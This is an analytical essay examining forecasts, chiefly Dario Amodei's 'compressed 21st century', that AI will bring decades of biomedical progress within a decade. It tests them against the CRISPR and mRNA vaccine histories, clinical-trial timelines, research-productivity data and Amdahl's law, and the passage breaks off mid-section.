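# Forecasts of a century of biomedical progress in a decade, and whether they need general AI agents

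## What do the forecasts of a "compressed 21st century" promise?

The "compressed 21st century" is a forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) will bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, introduced the phrase in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He defined a system he called "powerful AI", which did not exist when he wrote, counted the 5 to 10 years from its arrival, and listed the diseases he expected to see defeated. His forecast is more detailed than those of other executives, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who have made similar promises, usually in a sentence or two.

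Scientists already use AI programs built for single tasks. If such programs could deliver much of what Amodei describes, the promised cures would be a weaker reason to build far more general systems that act on their own.

### Tools, models and agents

A specialized tool is an AI system trained for one kind of scientific task and operated by people. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026), AlphaFold takes minutes to do work that used to take years.

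A general model can attempt many kinds of intellectual task. Most of today's general models, including Claude, are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using software or equipment. Anthropic launched an agent product, Claude Science, in June 2026. *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026) describes its coordinating agent, which starts specialist sub-agents for individual tasks, and its reviewer agent, which checks citations and calculations before the scientist gets the results.

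Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person choosing or approving each step, and it is separate from capability. In January 2026 Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told an audience that the company did not advise letting Claude write clinical trials and deal with the US drug regulator without the customer's involvement. Customers could follow this advice about supervision however capable Claude became. By the end of June, Buntz reports, Anthropic's Zubair Jandali was announcing that Claude could "run the work" of research rather than only help with it.

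### What starts the clock

Amodei avoids the more common term AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he finds imprecise and laden with science fiction. His "powerful AI" is probably similar in form to today's language models, and he gives it six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch.
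- It has every channel open to a person who works at a computer: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. Through these it can order materials, give people instructions and direct experiments, with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It accepts tasks that take hours, days or weeks and completes them autonomously, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification where necessary.
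- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design new equipment for its own use.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Slow software or the physical world may hold the copies back.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, some of them perhaps with extra training for particular jobs.

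He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In the terms defined above, this is a general model that works as a highly autonomous agent, in very large numbers. The definition requires all of these properties. A system that outdid every mathematician but needed a scientist to steer it through each stage of a project would not qualify, so the forecast period would not begin.

Amodei thought in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, but allowed that it could take much longer. Later in the essay he imagines his whole list achieved "7-12 years from now", which he describes as in line with an aggressive timeline for AI. That figure adds two years of waiting for powerful AI to the 5 to 10 years of progress, so the range is late 2031 to late 2036. If powerful AI arrived in 2030, the range would be 2035 to 2040. His forecast for medicine applies only if powerful AI arrives.

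He has a tenfold speedup in mind, meaning 50 years of progress in 5 or 100 in 10, though his wording also allows a fivefold one (50 years in 10) or a twentyfold one (100 in 5). He guesses that powerful AI could raise the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold, because he thinks a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology and are limited by talent. He is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years in one.

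People don't agree on how to measure a "year of progress", so the forecast is hard to score. Amodei measures progress against what human biologists would have done without AI, which nobody can observe. As substitutes, he suggests looking at what the 20th century achieved, extrapolating from the first two decades of the 21st, or asking what "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would bring. CRISPR is a technique for editing genes. CAR-T is a treatment in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack a disease.

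### The list of benefits

Amodei makes seven predictions about physical health and five about the mind. He warns that he did not use a rigorous method to make the physical health predictions and that they will almost certainly be wrong in the details.

| Subject | What Amodei predicts | What he holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Worldwide eradication depends on poverty and inequality; fast-evolving, drug-resistant hospital strains may hold out |
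| Cancer | Elimination of most cancer; cuts of 95% or more in deaths and in new cases "seem possible" | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
| Genetic disease | Prevention of most of it through embryo screening; cures for most existing patients with a safer descendant of CRISPR | Conditions that affect a large share of the body's cells may come last |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, quite possibly by simple means once researchers understand the cause | Damage already done may be very difficult to reverse |
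| Most other ailments | Improved treatment of diabetes, obesity, heart disease, autoimmune disease and more | He promises improvement here, not cures |
| "Biological freedom" | Full control by individuals over weight, appearance, reproduction and other processes | Equal access around the world is an open question |
| Lifespan | A doubling, to about 150 years | Nobody may be able to confirm it within the 5 to 10 years |
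| Mental illness | Probable cures or very effective treatment for most of it, including depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress | He is no expert in psychiatric disease |
| "Structural" conditions such as psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities | Possible treatment, perhaps by returning the adult brain to a more changeable state | He is very uncertain |
| Inherited risk of mental illness | Prevention through embryo screening | Many genes contribute, so screening could also remove good traits; it will be controversial |
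| Everyday troubles such as anger, anxiety and poor focus | Solutions, through new drugs and perhaps light or magnetic fields | Little |
| Ordinary experience | More of the moments people now find extraordinary, such as inspiration, love or peace; probably better thinking too | He says only that it "could" and "probably" will |

Only the forecasts for cancer and lifespan include a number. Amodei points out that cancer death rates have fallen about 2% a year for several decades, and infers that human science is already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. That follows, since a 2% annual decline compounds to about 87% over a hundred years. But at that rate, the 95% reduction he forecasts would take nearly 150 years. His forecast also covers new cases, whereas the trend he cites is for deaths alone.

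The figure of 150 years also comes from a trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the 20th century, and another doubling would give 150. Amodei concedes that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing premature deaths, many of them in childhood, while the next would require slowing ageing itself. But he argues that smooth trends in complex things tend to continue even when their causes change. He also cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%.

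Amodei's mental-health predictions rest on his guess that unaided human science would cure or prevent most mental illness within the next 100 years, through drugs and genetics, finer measurement of neurons, computational models of the brain, and behavioral methods such as an "AI coach". He then applies the same compression as for the rest of biology. A reader who doubts that a century of ordinary psychiatry would cure schizophrenia therefore has no reason to expect a cure from compressing that century. Amodei excludes "mind uploading", the copying of a human brain into software, from the compressed period.

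Much of the remaining vagueness comes from verbs such as "eliminate", which could mean that someone has discovered a cure for a disease, that a regulator has approved it, or that patients everywhere have received it. Amodei wants the last of these, since he hopes that any mention of disease will one day sound to today's children the way scurvy or smallpox sounds now. But he treats the spread of medicine to poor countries as a separate problem, in another part of the essay. The time between discovery and approval is long enough to matter for every forecast of this kind.

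### From a drug target to an approved drug

Most new medicines begin with a target, which is a molecule in the body (usually a protein) whose activity researchers believe they can change to treat a disease. Chemists and biologists then search for compounds that act on the target. They modify the best of them until they have a candidate that is potent, reaches the right part of the body and shows no obvious toxicity. In preclinical work they test the candidate in cells and animals, largely to learn whether it is safe enough to give to people and at what dose. In the United States the developer must submit this evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before human trials can begin.

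Those trials normally run in three phases, and the sizes and durations given here are the FDA's typical figures. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to study its safety and find a suitable dose, which takes several months. Phase 2 enrolls up to several hundred patients who have the disease, lasts from a few months to two years, and gives the first real indication of whether the drug works. Phase 3 usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. Researchers assign patients to the groups at random so that they can attribute a difference in results to the drug. Phase 3 needs many patients because a modest benefit is hard to distinguish from chance in a small group.

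If the results are good, the developer applies for approval. For a new drug, the FDA aims to decide within about ten months of accepting the application, or six if the drug has priority. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter Phase 1 are never approved, mostly because they don't work well enough or they harm patients. Kalinic, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, cites a user of the social network X who calculated that the 20 most recently approved drugs took an average of 14 years to get from first human test to approval. The figure is unchecked and the sample is small, but it gives an idea of how long the human stage can take.

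An AI system that finds a promising molecule in an afternoon has therefore finished an early step. All the later stages still involve animal studies, patient trials and waiting, unless developers change how they run them.

### What Altman and Hassabis promised

In September 2025 Altman published a blog post, *Abundant Intelligence*, arguing for far more computing capacity. He wrote that with 10 gigawatts, about the electrical output of ten large nuclear reactors, AI might figure out how to cure cancer, or might instead provide a personal tutor for every student on earth. He added that a world short of computing would have to choose between them.

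Altman thus specifies little besides the power supply. A gigawatt measures how fast a data center uses energy, so the amount of computation also depends on how long the machines run, and he gives no duration. He does not describe the system that would do the work or name the cancers. "Figure out how to cure" might mean only finding a convincing idea that would still have to be tested in trials.

Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might cut the time to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. Asked whether that meant the end of disease, he said it was within reach, maybe in the next decade or so. *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*, in Financial Express, still cites both claims and notes that he points to AlphaFold, which has mapped more than 200 million protein structures, as evidence of how fast AI can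 advance science. Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026) reported that he left the post in August 2026 to become DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that uses AI to look for new medicines.

The first part of Hassabis's claim, designing a drug in weeks, would shorten the work between target and candidate. The second, ending disease within a decade, would also require candidates to pass trials for every disease, including those that still lack a good target. He did not say what kind of AI would be sufficient, or whether "the end of disease" means that cures exist or that people have received them.

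### How Amodei's forecast has changed since 2024

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Amodei repeated his guess of a hundred years of biological progress in five or ten, and said human lifespan might double in that time. His staff adopted the phrase too. Jonah Cool, who heads Anthropic's life sciences partnerships, cited the essay as his inspiration when the company announced work with two American research organizations, according to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). Kauderer-Abrams had been more guarded in October 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that he said AI could speed up analysis and regulatory paperwork but not clinical trials.

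Amodei himself was cautious at the launch of Claude Science on 30 June 2026. Buntz quoted him as saying of AI as a general scientific collaborator, "I can't be confident, because we don't know the future, but I'm optimistic." Asharq Al-Awsat, in *«كلود للبحث العلمي»* ("Claude for scientific research"), reported from the same event that he did not expect the great acceleration within two years, and that he said it "may" come in a decade.

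In July he told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, the rate the essay forecasts. The IBTimes UK article *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* lists the three obstacles he named: the abilities of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around scientific research.

In August, critics complained that Amodei's public statements about AI were too gloomy. He replied on X that he believed "it will actually be possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years" (CBS News, *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*). In the same exchange, he said he cared about speed partly because his father died of hepatitis C a few years before drugs that cure about 95% of patients became available (Business Today, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*). He also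 argued that marketing campaigns about curing cancer would not win the public's trust. He wrote that most people find the claim deceptive, and called it "more a cliché than it is inspiring" (quoted in Kalinic).

Three months later, Anthropic was selling shares to the public. In a video for investors released on 10 November 2026, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", Financial Express reports. He had promised less in 2024, when he expected improved treatments for heart disease, said Alzheimer's damage in existing patients might be very difficult to reverse, and thought most mental illness could "probably" be cured. Anthropic's prospectus, the legal document that accompanies a share sale, was more cautious. The passage CBS News quotes describes AI as "potentially curing" a similar set of diseases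 and gives no date.

A chief executive who is raising money has an obvious reason to promise a lot. Amodei acknowledged the problem in 2024, when he wrote that AI companies talking about the benefits of AI "can come off like propagandists". On X, Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, said of the prediction, "I think that would be amazing and I think it's not likely."

On 19 November, the day the shares began trading, Amodei returned to a forecast closer to the one in his essay. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* reports that he believes powerful enough AI, working alongside people, could fit a hundred years of advances in science and medicine into ten. He added that results were still early and that clinical trials took time.

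The forecast dates have hardly changed. Counting 5 to 10 years from August 2026 gives 2031 to 2036, the same window as the "7-12 years" of October 2024, and "less than a decade" from the investor video also ends in 2036. The expected arrival of the "country of geniuses", which starts the count, has been less steady. Early in 2026, Patel introduced the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* by saying that Amodei thought it was just a few years away. If it arrived at the end of 2028, the essay's range of 5 to 10 years would put the promised medicine between the end of 2033 and the end of 2038. The promise to investors would then leave less than eight years for everything on their list, including trials.

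## Why would smarter AI make biology ten times faster?

Amodei's tenfold speedup rests on a short argument about where progress in biology has come from, which separates into five premises:

1. Scientists make about one major discovery a year, and together these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology.
2. Most of them are tools for measuring living things, or for changing them precisely and in a way that scientists can adapt to new uses.
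3. The rate of discovery depends on talent. With many more talented and creative researchers, it could rise tenfold or more.
4. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so different teams can pursue them at the same time.
5. Everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from them.

Amodei's examples include microscopes, genome sequencing, CRISPR and optogenetics, which lets researchers make a neuron fire by shining light on it. He also lists mRNA vaccines, CAR-T, and a few insights such as the theory that germs cause disease. He thinks tools matter so much because they get around biology's complexity and its shortage of clean data. For example, a scientist who can switch off a single gene can test what it does directly instead of guessing from correlations.

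Amodei qualifies the first premise with "arguably" and gives no count. Nobody can check "one a year" against his list, because some entries, such as microscopy, cover many inventions over many decades, and germ theory dates from the 19th century. The fifth premise matters more than it seems to, because if major discoveries drive only a little over half of progress, the rest could keep its old pace and hold down the total. His argument therefore works only if nearly all of medicine follows once the tools exist. Apart from his remarks on clinical trials and on how readily people adopt new medicines, he offers no evidence that it would.

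In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, McCarty argues that tools such as CRISPR and mRNA vaccines themselves come from a deeper understanding of cells, which scientists get from experiments and better data. In a footnote, Amodei quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner to show the importance of techniques. Brenner thought that science depends on new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, probably in that order. Because he put ideas last, the quotation also partly supports McCarty.

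### Why Amodei thinks talent is the limit

The third premise is crucial, and Amodei gives three reasons for it. The first is that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. He takes this as a sign of skill, since a long random search through experiments would spread the successes among more people.

His second reason is that the discoveries often came years later than they could have, either because no one had acted on knowledge that already existed or because colleagues refused to support a promising idea. The third is that successful projects were often "scrappy", or afterthoughts that few people expected to work. If money and equipment were the limit, he reasons, the big projects would have made the discoveries.

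He also cites AlphaFold, which outperformed decades of careful physics modeling, as a proof of principle, though he concedes that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. From all this and his experience as a biologist, he concludes that scientists who were smarter and better at connecting what is already known could make hundreds of major discoveries.

### CRISPR: was it waiting for an idea?

Amodei's main example of a late discovery is CRISPR. He writes that biologists had known of this component of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. The dates are about right, but in the 1980s nobody knew it was part of an immune system.

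In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues reported an odd stretch of DNA beside a gene they were studying in the bacterium *E. coli*. The same short sequence appeared five times, with 32 letters of other DNA between copies. Biologists later named the repeats CRISPR and the DNA between them "spacers". The spacers turned out to be mostly fragments of DNA from viruses and other invaders that the bacterium's ancestors had met. The cell copies each spacer into a strand of RNA, which guides a cutting protein, such as Cas9, to any DNA that matches. Scientists can direct Cas9 to a different gene by supplying a different RNA.

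Eric Lander, then head of the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, traced the path from the repeats to gene editing in *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016). When he published it, his institute was in a patent dispute with the inventors Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier. MIT Technology Review's *A Scientist’s Contested History of CRISPR* (2016) warned that readers might find Lander's account one-sided. The Berkeley biologist Michael Eisen complained that Lander had minimized Doudna's contributions, according to Genotopia's *A Whig History of CRISPR*. The quarrel is mainly about credit for the final steps. Lander agrees on the order of events with *History of CRISPR-Cas from Encounter with a Mysterious Repeated Sequence* (Ishino, Krupovic and Forterre, 2018).

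| Date | Step | What the step needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1987 | Ishino's group reports the repeats | Months of difficult sequencing, which now takes a day |
| 2005 | Three groups report that spacers match viruses and other invading DNA | Enough viral DNA in public databases; a willing journal |
| 2007 | Scientists at Danisco, a food-ingredients company, and their colleagues show that bacteria become resistant by adding viral DNA to their CRISPR region | The idea that CRISPR gives immunity; a laboratory test |
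| 2008 | Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer show that CRISPR targets DNA and predict its use in gene editing | Evidence that CRISPR gives immunity |
| 2011 | Charpentier and Jörg Vogel discover tracrRNA, a second RNA that Cas9 needs | New high-volume sequencing machines |
| 2012 | Two teams program Cas9 to cut chosen DNA in a test tube | Knowledge of the parts |
| January 2013 | Feng Zhang and George Church publish gene editing in human cells | Trial and error in living cells |

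The longest delay was in working out what the spacers meant, and it seems to have been caused by a lack of data. Ishino and colleagues write that it was "hardly possible" to predict the function of the repeats in 1987, because scientists had sequenced too little DNA, especially from viruses and other mobile elements. Francisco Mojica of the University of Alicante spent about ten years trying to explain them. He had searched public databases for DNA similar to the spacers without success, but when he tried again in August 2003, one spacer matched a virus that infects *E. coli*. By the end of the week he had checked 4,500 spacers and found that 88 resembled known sequences. Two-thirds of those matches were to viruses or to plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria pass to one another.

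The DNA databases had grown while Mojica worked. GenBank (2002), the American archive, listed 15.5 million letters of DNA for 1987 and 15.8 billion for 2001. In March 2003 its Japanese partner, DDBJ (2003), reported 30 billion, nearly 2,000 times the 1987 figure. Mojica had repeated an old search on a larger database, but Lander doesn't date the failed attempts, so the matches could have been in the databases for some time before Mojica looked again. Running the same search on archived copies from the 1990s could settle this.

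The next few years fit Amodei's account better. Four journals rejected Mojica's paper, which appeared 18 months after his discovery. A French group that had independently reached the same conclusion was also rejected four times. Researchers were also slow to connect CRISPR with gene editing. Biologists had known since the 1990s that cutting both strands of DNA at a chosen place makes editing far more efficient, and they were looking for an easy way to make the cut. Marraffini and Sontheimer predicted in 2008 that CRISPR could provide one. Yet Zhang, who was building gene-editing tools in Boston, took up CRISPR only in February 2011, when he heard a talk about it and then read everything published on the subject. *What history tells us XXXVII. CRISPR-Cas* describes genome editing as the result of an "explosive encounter" between two separate research programs. An AI system that had read the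 literature of both could have made the connection more than two years earlier.

But an earlier meeting would not have supplied the missing parts. Charpentier had already used a computer search to find the region that encodes tracrRNA, but she couldn't follow it up until Vogel's sequencing method let them catalog all the RNA in the bacterium. Nobody could deduce whether a bacterial system would work in a human cell, where the genome is about a thousand times larger and is tightly packed in a nucleus. In September 2012, experts still doubted that it would. Zhang found out by testing versions of Cas9 from two bacteria and several forms of tracrRNA, and he submitted his paper 20 months after the talk.

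The 18 months of rejections and the two years or so before Zhang heard about CRISPR add up to less than four of Amodei's 25 years. Smarter scientists might have saved more time by choosing better experiments, but we can't tell from the history how much. A tenfold speedup would shorten the nine and a half years between Mojica's search and editing in human cells to less than one. Zhang's part alone took longer than that, although with more people he could have tested more of his variants at the same time.

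### mRNA vaccines: a better case of neglect

Amodei cites the inventor of mRNA vaccines as a scientist whose colleagues failed to support a promising direction. These vaccines give cells temporary instructions for making one protein from a virus, so that the immune system learns to recognize it. By 1984 researchers could make working mRNA in a test tube. In 1990 a team that included University of Wisconsin scientists injected mRNA into mice and found that the mice's muscle cells made the protein it encoded.

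A major obstacle was that synthetic mRNA set off inflammation. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, at the University of Pennsylvania, reported in 2005 that a small chemical change to one of its building blocks largely prevented this. Karikó had struggled to get grants through the 1990s, and the university demoted her in 1995. Better judgment by funders would plausibly have brought the fix forward by several years, so this part of the history supports Amodei.

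Other parts had to wait for separate technologies. mRNA breaks down quickly, and chemists took years to develop fatty particles that could protect it and carry it into cells. In 2018, the FDA approved the first medicine to use such particles, which carried a different kind of RNA. The leading COVID vaccines also relied on a way of holding the virus's spike protein in the right shape, which structural biologists published in 2017 after studying related coronaviruses. These components were ready when Chinese scientists released the new virus's genome in January 2020, and the first human trial began in March. A more farsighted funder in 1995 could have sped up all of this work, but only by paying for chemistry and structural biology as well as Karikó's research.

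### What a list of successes can't show

All three of Amodei's reasons come from projects that succeeded. To tell whether talent or small size leads to discoveries, we also need to know how many talented people and small projects produced nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that biologists run 1,000 small projects, of which 1% make a major discovery, and 20 large ones, of which 20% do. A list of major discoveries would then include ten from small projects and four from large ones, even though each large project was 20 times as likely to succeed.

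Some of the low-budget projects also depended on expensive ones. Mojica turned to computer searches because his university gave him hardly any money or laboratory space, which is the kind of story Amodei has in mind. But the search worked because other people had paid for the sequencing. *The CRISPR tool kit for genome editing and beyond* attributes the recognition of the spacers to the many genomes sequenced during the Human Genome Project, including those of viruses that infect bacteria. That public project cost billions of dollars.

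CRISPR only partly fits the claim that the same few people keep making the discoveries. Zhang is a good example, since he had helped to develop optogenetics as a doctoral student. But Lander credits a dozen or so main scientists, many of them near the start of their careers, and his map of their work covers twelve cities in nine countries. Philippe Horvath worked for a company that made bacterial cultures for yogurt and cheese, and another contributor ran a laboratory for the French defense ministry. When the same people do make repeated discoveries, one explanation is skill, and another is that a first success brings money, students and equipment, which make a second one easier.

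Simultaneous discovery counts more heavily against Amodei. Three groups reported within eight months in 2005 that the spacers came from viruses. In 2012 Virginijus Siksnys, in Lithuania, submitted his paper on programmable cutting two months before Charpentier and Doudna. After Zhang and Church published in January 2013, three more groups reported cutting or editing genes with CRISPR by the end of the month. Several groups took each step soon after the data or the parts became available. If exceptional talent had been the limit, one brilliant scientist would probably have been years ahead of everyone else. The short gaps suggest that a cleverer scientist would have gained only months.

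Amodei has a reasonable reply. The groups weren't fully independent, since Church was responding partly to the paper by Charpentier and Doudna and helped two of the three later groups. Also, only a few laboratories studied CRISPR in the early 2000s. If hundreds had, or if an AI had worked on every obscure puzzle in microbiology at once, somebody might have noticed each opportunity sooner. Simultaneous discovery shows that a problem gets solved quickly once many groups are working on it, but it is weaker evidence about how long it takes for anyone to start.

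### Does more research effort still produce more discoveries?

If talent limits progress, adding researchers should increase discoveries roughly in proportion. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, is the best-known attempt to measure this. They estimated research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. They found that the computer industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of components on a chip as it had needed in the early 1970s. In medicine, the number of new drugs approved per unit of effort had fallen by 2014 to about a fifth of its 1970 level.

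Taken at face value, these figures mean that ten times as many researchers would produce much less than ten times as many drugs. But they also make Amodei's target easier to reach, because if each new discovery costs humans more than the last, the century he wants to compress will contain less progress unless research budgets keep growing.

The writer Alexey Guzey objected to the paper's measuring new ideas by total factor productivity, a statistic for how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital. His objection doesn't apply to the figures for drugs, but those have two other problems. Counting approvals gives a minor variation on an old drug the same weight as a cure. And the cost of developing a drug includes its clinical trials, which have become more expensive, so the decline may not mean that good ideas are scarcer. The rising cost of trials doesn't help Amodei's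 argument much, because it suggests that the constraint has moved from talent to trials.

His best answer is that he is talking about better researchers, while Bloom and his co-authors measured the returns to research spending. Companies hiring 18 times as many engineers probably had to settle for less gifted ones. Nobody has data on what happens when every researcher in a field is more capable than any human expert, so past trends give reason to doubt that progress would rise in proportion to talent, but they can't rule it out.

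### Why ten and not a hundred?

Amodei introduces the tenfold figure with "it's my guess". His five premises don't independently support it, because the third already assumes the tenfold increase and the conclusion repeats it. His three reasons for that premise support the claim that more talent would bring discoveries sooner, but they don't imply a factor of ten rather than two or five. His belief that hundreds of discoveries are waiting to be made is also a judgment from experience. It matters because ten major discoveries a year for ten years would use up a hundred of them.

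Amodei is more explicit about why the figure isn't a hundred. Some discoveries can't be made until earlier ones provide the necessary tools or knowledge, as gene editing depended on the discovery of tracrRNA. Experiments also take time, and scientists have to repeat them with changes because they can't work everything out by logic. Fitting 100 years of progress into one, he writes, would require getting a lot right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of microscopes and expensive laboratory facilities.

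This is a limit on latency, the time one project takes from start to finish. Throughput, the number of projects that finish each year, can still rise if many teams work in parallel. Amodei can therefore entertain a hundredfold speedup over ten years but doubt it over a single year, because the longer period gives slow projects time to finish.

Latency also matters for the fifth premise, that medicine mostly follows from the tools. Regulators first approved a CRISPR medicine, a treatment for inherited blood disorders, in November 2023, almost eleven years after Zhang and Church published their results. At that pace, a tool invented by powerful AI in its first week would lead to an approved treatment only after Amodei's ten years had ended.

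## How much can total progress speed up if some steps cannot?

Almost eleven years passed between the first use of CRISPR to edit human cells and the first approved CRISPR medicine. Smarter scientists could have shortened only some of the steps in between. Computer scientists have a formula for this kind of problem, which goes back to a 1967 paper by the computer designer Gene Amdahl. He pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program they can share.

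### Amdahl's law

Suppose AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the fraction of the original time that the untouched work still takes, and p/s is the fraction that the accelerated work now takes. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the job takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its original time, so it speeds up about 5.3 times. Even if AI did that 90% instantly, the job would be only ten times faster, because the other tenth would take as long as before.

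| Share of work accelerated | That share goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The tenfold speedup of all biomedical progress that Amodei has in mind is therefore possible only if AI accelerates at least 90% of the work.

Amdahl's law is simple algebra, but it can mislead. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) notes that the law assumes a fixed split between work that can be sped up and work that cannot. In biology, AI might change that split, for example by replacing an experiment with a calculation. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, uses the law to show that making a fifth of a job 20 times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster. It also warns that real workflows are not serial. Laboratories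 run many projects at once, and people work on one step while they wait for another.

Even a small share of work that AI cannot speed up can greatly limit the total speedup. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) estimates that highly advanced AI could speed up thinking tasks by at most about 100 times and physical laboratory tasks by about 25 times. These limits are generous because they are based on results from specific and often optimized settings. If research time were split equally between thinking and laboratory work, research would be 40 times faster overall. But if a tenth of the time were spent on waiting that AI could not shorten, and the rest were split equally, research would be only about 8 times faster.

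### Is 90% of science routine?

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) uses Amdahl's law to explain Amodei's forecast. Liang models a person directing AI agents through a task made up of many small decisions. A decision is routine if the agent can predict what the person wants, and novel if the person has to supply the judgment. The novel decisions correspond to 1 − p. Liang then supposes that roughly 90% of scientific labor is routine and that 10% is a chain of insights, each dependent on the results of the one before. This limits the speedup to tenfold, which according to Liang yields "exactly the 5–10 year timeline".

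The match is weaker than Liang suggests. The overall speedup would reach ten only if AI did the routine work instantly, but Liang calls only a tenfold acceleration of that work plausible. The overall speedup would then be 5.3, so 50 years of progress would take nine and a half years and a century would take 19. This fits the bottom of Amodei's range but not the top.

Liang gives no source for the 90%, and the result depends heavily on it, since 80% would put the ceiling at 5 and 95% at 20. The closest thing to a check is the share of American research spending that goes to labor, about 70%, which MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) cite for another purpose in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. That figure covers every field, includes both thinking and bench work, and measures money instead of time, so it can't settle the question. If time were divided the same way as money, though, an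 AI that did all of that labor instantly would speed up research by only 3.3 times.

The bigger problem is that Liang puts insight in the slow tenth. Amodei's powerful AI is supposed to be better than a Nobel laureate at having insights, so people would not need to supply them. Liang concedes elsewhere that an AI thinking 100 times faster than a human could compress a year of sequential insight into a few days. Liang also puts running assays (laboratory tests) in the fast 90%, but explicitly leaves laboratory experiments and clinical trials out of the model and says they "may dominate" in drug discovery. A more natural split for medicine would put thinking in the fast part and experiments and trials in the slow part. Nobody has a good estimate of how large the slow part would be across all of biology, but we can work through an example for a single drug.

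### A drug discovered ten times faster

Suppose researchers need 4 years to find a drug candidate and prepare it for human testing, and trials then take 7.5 years, for a total of 11.5 years. If AI makes the first stage ten times faster, the total falls to 0.4 + 7.5 = 7.9 years, a speedup of less than 1.5 times. Reducing the first stage to zero would save only about another five months.

To make the whole process ten times faster, developers would have to finish everything, including trials, in under 14 months. The example may also be too favorable to the forecast. If the time from first human test to approval is instead 14 years, the unverified average mentioned earlier, the same improvement in discovery would leave a total of 14.4 years. A drug that took that long would not reach patients within Amodei's ten years if it were discovered after powerful AI arrived.

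### More drugs, but not sooner

The example follows one drug, so it measures latency, or how long each drug takes. Throughput, the number of drugs approved each year, could rise far more. John Gustafson made a similar reply to Amdahl in 1988, observing that people with bigger computers tend to take on bigger problems instead of solving the old ones faster. If laboratories sent ten times as many candidates into trials, and enough patients enrolled, regulators could eventually approve ten times as many drugs a year, even if each one still took 7.9 years.

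Because trials are slow, approvals would speed up only late in the decade. With 7.5-year trials, a candidate that enters them more than 2.5 years into the decade finishes too late to count. For the first 7.9 years, approvals would continue at the old rate, because they would all come from candidates that were already in trials or nearly ready for them when powerful AI arrived. Approvals would then run at ten times that rate for the remaining 2.1 years. If the same proportion of candidates succeeded as before, the decade would deliver 7.9 + 21, or about 29, years' worth of new drugs at the old pace.

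Under these assumptions, 50 years' worth of drugs would arrive after about 12 years and a century's worth after about 17. Delivering a century's worth within ten years would require about 44 times as many candidates, nearly all of them in the first two years. AI might improve these numbers by choosing candidates that fail less often, but a higher success rate doesn't make the first approvals come earlier.

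Parallel projects also can't learn from each other until they have results. If researchers need to see how one drug performs in patients before they can design a better one, a decade allows only one full round of trials. Amodei's forecast is much easier to defend if "progress" means laboratory discoveries, which don't have to wait for trials, than if it means cures.

### How much extra research effort would it take?

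The philosopher MacAskill and his coauthor Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They mainly worry that institutions won't keep up with the dangers. Their forecast covers all technology, and its decade starts soon after AI's total research effort matches that of humans.

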